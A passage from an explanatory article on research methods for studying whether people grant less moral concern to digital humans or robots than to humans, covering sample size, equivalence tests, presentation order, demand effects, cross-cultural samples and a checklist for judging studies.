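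De Freitas and colleagues aimed for 100 people per group in three of their studies, enough to detect a standardised difference of about 0.4. They report this as "r = 0.40", but r normally stands for a correlation, and a correlation of .40 would equal a standardised difference of about 0.87. The groups were easily large enough for the main comparisons, such as the difference of 2.95 in perceived consciousness and soul between the woman and the supposed robot, but too small to show that no difference remained after statistical controls. The p = .706 result implies a standard error of about half a point, so at least 0.6 points of the original 1.56-point gap in expected service could have remained.

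The matched videos of abuse give a more precise result. Bartneck and Keijsers' p-value implies a 90 per cent interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.3 points for the difference between the robot and the human victim on the seven-point scale. This rules out a large difference, but it shows equal treatment only if a difference of 0.3 points is too small to matter.

A larger sample reduces only chance error. If participants doubt that Elena feels pain, testing more of them will make the estimate of the total gap more precise, but it won't show how much of that gap is a substrate penalty.

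### Showing one being or both

Researchers need far fewer participants if each person rates both beings, because comparing each person's two ratings removes the effect of some people giving high ratings to everything. If ratings of Maria and Elena correlate at .5, detecting a standardised difference of 0.2 takes about 196 people, compared with 784 split between two groups. Showing equivalence within 0.2 takes about 214, compared with 856.

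Seeing both beings can change how people judge them. The behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee showed this effect with two second-hand music dictionaries, one in perfect condition and the other with twice as many entries but a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among people who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered more, because people could not tell whether a given number of entries was good without a comparison.

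A participant who rates both Maria, a human, and Elena, a computer, can see that they differ mainly in substrate. She may give them the same rating to be consistent or to avoid looking prejudiced, or she may decide that the difference must matter because the researcher made it so prominent. If participants rate only one of them, an 80 for Elena may mean "a lot of concern for a computer", while an 80 for Maria may mean "not much for a human". Participants who see both are more likely to use the same standard for each.

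De Freitas and colleagues' fifth study comes closest to testing this with humans and robots. Having participants rate the employee as a human before they learned she was a robot barely affected how they rated her as a robot (standardised difference 0.05, 90 per cent interval about −0.11 to 0.21). However, participants didn't know during the first rating that a comparison was coming, and they were judging customer service, not moral concern.

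Side-by-side presentation may also encourage people to think harder, which can change whom they favour. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, found that people favoured dogs over other animals more strongly when asked to think emotionally than when asked to deliberate. They suggest that people especially like dogs but, on reflection, give them roughly the same moral status as pigs. If substrate works similarly, a participant might feel more for Maria and still conclude on reflection that Elena counts equally. Emotional and reflective questions would then produce different gaps between the two, and both results could be accurate.

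A researcher can get both kinds of evidence by choosing at random which being each participant rates first, without mentioning the other until the first rating is complete. The results might look like this invented example:

| Ratings compared | Maria | Elena | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings only | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| People who rated Maria first | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| People who rated Elena first | 95 | 70 | 25 |

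The first ratings alone work like a study in which each person sees one being. Here the gap between the beings is wider within each person's pair of ratings than it is between the first ratings, so comparing the beings has increased it. A researcher cannot find this out with a fixed order, like the robot-first order that McLaughlin and Rose used.

The order of questions about belief and concern also matters, because people may adjust their second answer to match their first. Researchers can randomise the order or leave time between the questions. De Freitas and colleagues left two days between their attitude questions and the main survey for this reason, but only 688 of the 900 people came back.

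### Demand effects

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what the researcher expects and change their answers to fit. In a substrate study, this could raise or lower ratings of the computer. Participants who think the researcher is looking for prejudice may hide theirs, while those who suspect a test of gullibility may deliberately rate the computer low.

Demand effects in online surveys seem to be small. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the results, and even paying participants to give the expected answers did not consistently change them. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth hinted at the desired answer in 11 standard tasks and estimated from the responses that demand effects could typically account for about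 0.13 standard deviations.

A demand effect of 0.13 could not produce the large gaps between humans and robots. It would matter much more to a claim that no penalty remains, since it is well over half of an equivalence bound of 0.2. The experiments that measured this effect also concerned politics and economic decisions, and people may be more eager to give a respectable answer about whose pain matters.

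Researchers can measure demand effects directly by telling a random third of participants that the research team expects people to favour Maria, another third that the team expects people to treat both equally, and the rest nothing. If the gap in how participants treat the two is about the same in all three groups, demand effects are unlikely to explain it. Asking participants at the end whether they were suspicious is less useful, because someone can believe everything in the text and still guess the hypothesis.

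Another approach is to use a conjoint design, which makes the hypothesis harder to guess. If Maria and Elena also differed in age, personality and length of headache, substrate would be one difference among several.

### Who takes part, and where

Most of this research uses online volunteers who read about imaginary beings. Researchers have to use hypothetical scenarios because no digital humans exist, but people may react differently to a digital human they have talked to for a year. The volunteers also differ from the general public: in two of De Freitas and colleagues' studies, their average age was 26. Anthis and colleagues surveyed nationally representative US samples and found that moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023, so even a good estimate can become outdated.

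Results from one country may not hold in another. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz noted that earlier studies comparing how people morally judge robots and humans in dilemmas had all used US participants. Researchers often choose Japan for comparison because Shinto, its traditional religion, allows that objects can have spirits.

Castelo and Sarvary (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, showed 200 Americans and 193 Japanese people one of four pictures. Two were of real robots. The other two were the same photograph of a woman, labelled as either a human or a robot. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would feel with the person or robot pictured.

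| Average comfort | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Woman labelled as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Same photograph labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Gap | 3.74 | 1.74 |

The gap was less than half as large in Japan, perhaps partly because of differences in belief. In another study by the same researchers, Japanese participants credited robots with more consciousness than Americans did (3.24 against 1.38 out of 10) and much more of a soul (2.93 against 0.71). If Japanese participants' weaker doubts about robot minds narrow the gap, the penalty for substrate alone could be the same in both countries. But the gap was in comfort, and only the robots were described, as home assistants.

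In the same study, describing a robot as able to understand and express emotions lowered Americans' comfort from 6.78 to 5.86 but raised Japanese participants' from 5.02 to 5.64. A sentence meant to reduce doubt that a robot has feelings may therefore also make American readers less comfortable with the robot.

Castelo and Sarvary's work also shows the risk of concluding from a non-significant result that there is no effect. In their first study, they concluded that a robot's human likeness did not affect the comfort of their 143 Japanese participants (p = .103). In their second study, human likeness did affect Japanese participants' comfort (p < .001), although the effect was smaller than among Americans.

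In *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (2023), Ikari, Sato and colleagues measured moral concern more directly. They asked 1,802 people in the US and 1,979 in Japan how acceptable it was to mistreat a robot in 13 situations, such as shooting at it with a pellet gun. Japanese participants objected more, with a standardised difference of 0.54. Participants didn't rate the same acts against a human, so the study can't show whether the gap in moral concern between humans and robots is smaller in Japan.

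The two countries did not differ significantly in how far people treated objects as alive (p = .626). The samples were large enough that the 90 per cent interval for the difference lies within about 0.1 standard deviations of zero, so the averages were close. These data therefore give little support to the explanation that Japanese people see life in objects generally. The cultural difference may concern robots in particular.

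Other findings suggest that doubt about feelings will matter in many countries. In *Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life among adults and children*, Weisman, Legare and colleagues found that people in the US, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu all distinguished thinking from bodily sensation. It is therefore plausible that people in all five countries would more readily accept that a digital human thinks than that it feels pain. *Attributions of moral standing across six diverse cultures* (2024) reports a survey of 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, the moral standing people attributed to a being was most strongly related to how sentient they thought it was.

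### A checklist for judging a study

| Question to ask | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Do the beings also differ in species, origin, ownership or backups? | Attributing the effect of another difference to substrate |
| Does the text say that both beings feel the same, with equal stakes? | Comparing beings with unequal stated capacities or unequal losses |
| Did participants report what they believed about each being? | Mistaking capacity doubt for a substrate penalty |
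| Did the main analysis keep people who disbelieved the text? | Comparing different kinds of people after exclusions |
| Does the measure capture concern for the being itself? | Treating comfort, good manners or respect for property as moral concern |
| Can the measure show the size of a preference? | Missing a gap when both beings get top marks, or exaggerating a tiny one in a forced choice |
| Did the researchers change beliefs or match the doubt, and not only adjust for beliefs statistically? | Treating a correlation between belief and concern as cause and effect |
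| Was the sample large enough to detect the difference in question? | Reading a missed difference as evidence of none |
| If the study claims no penalty, does the 90 per cent interval lie within a bound set in advance? | Treating a non-significant result as proof of equality |
| Did the order vary at random, and do first ratings show the same gap? | Mistaking an effect of comparison or question order for an effect of substrate |
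| Did the researchers test whether hints about the hypothesis changed the answers? | Mistaking a wish to please, or to look unprejudiced, for a moral view |
| Who took part, in which country and in what year? | Generalising from one group of people at one time |
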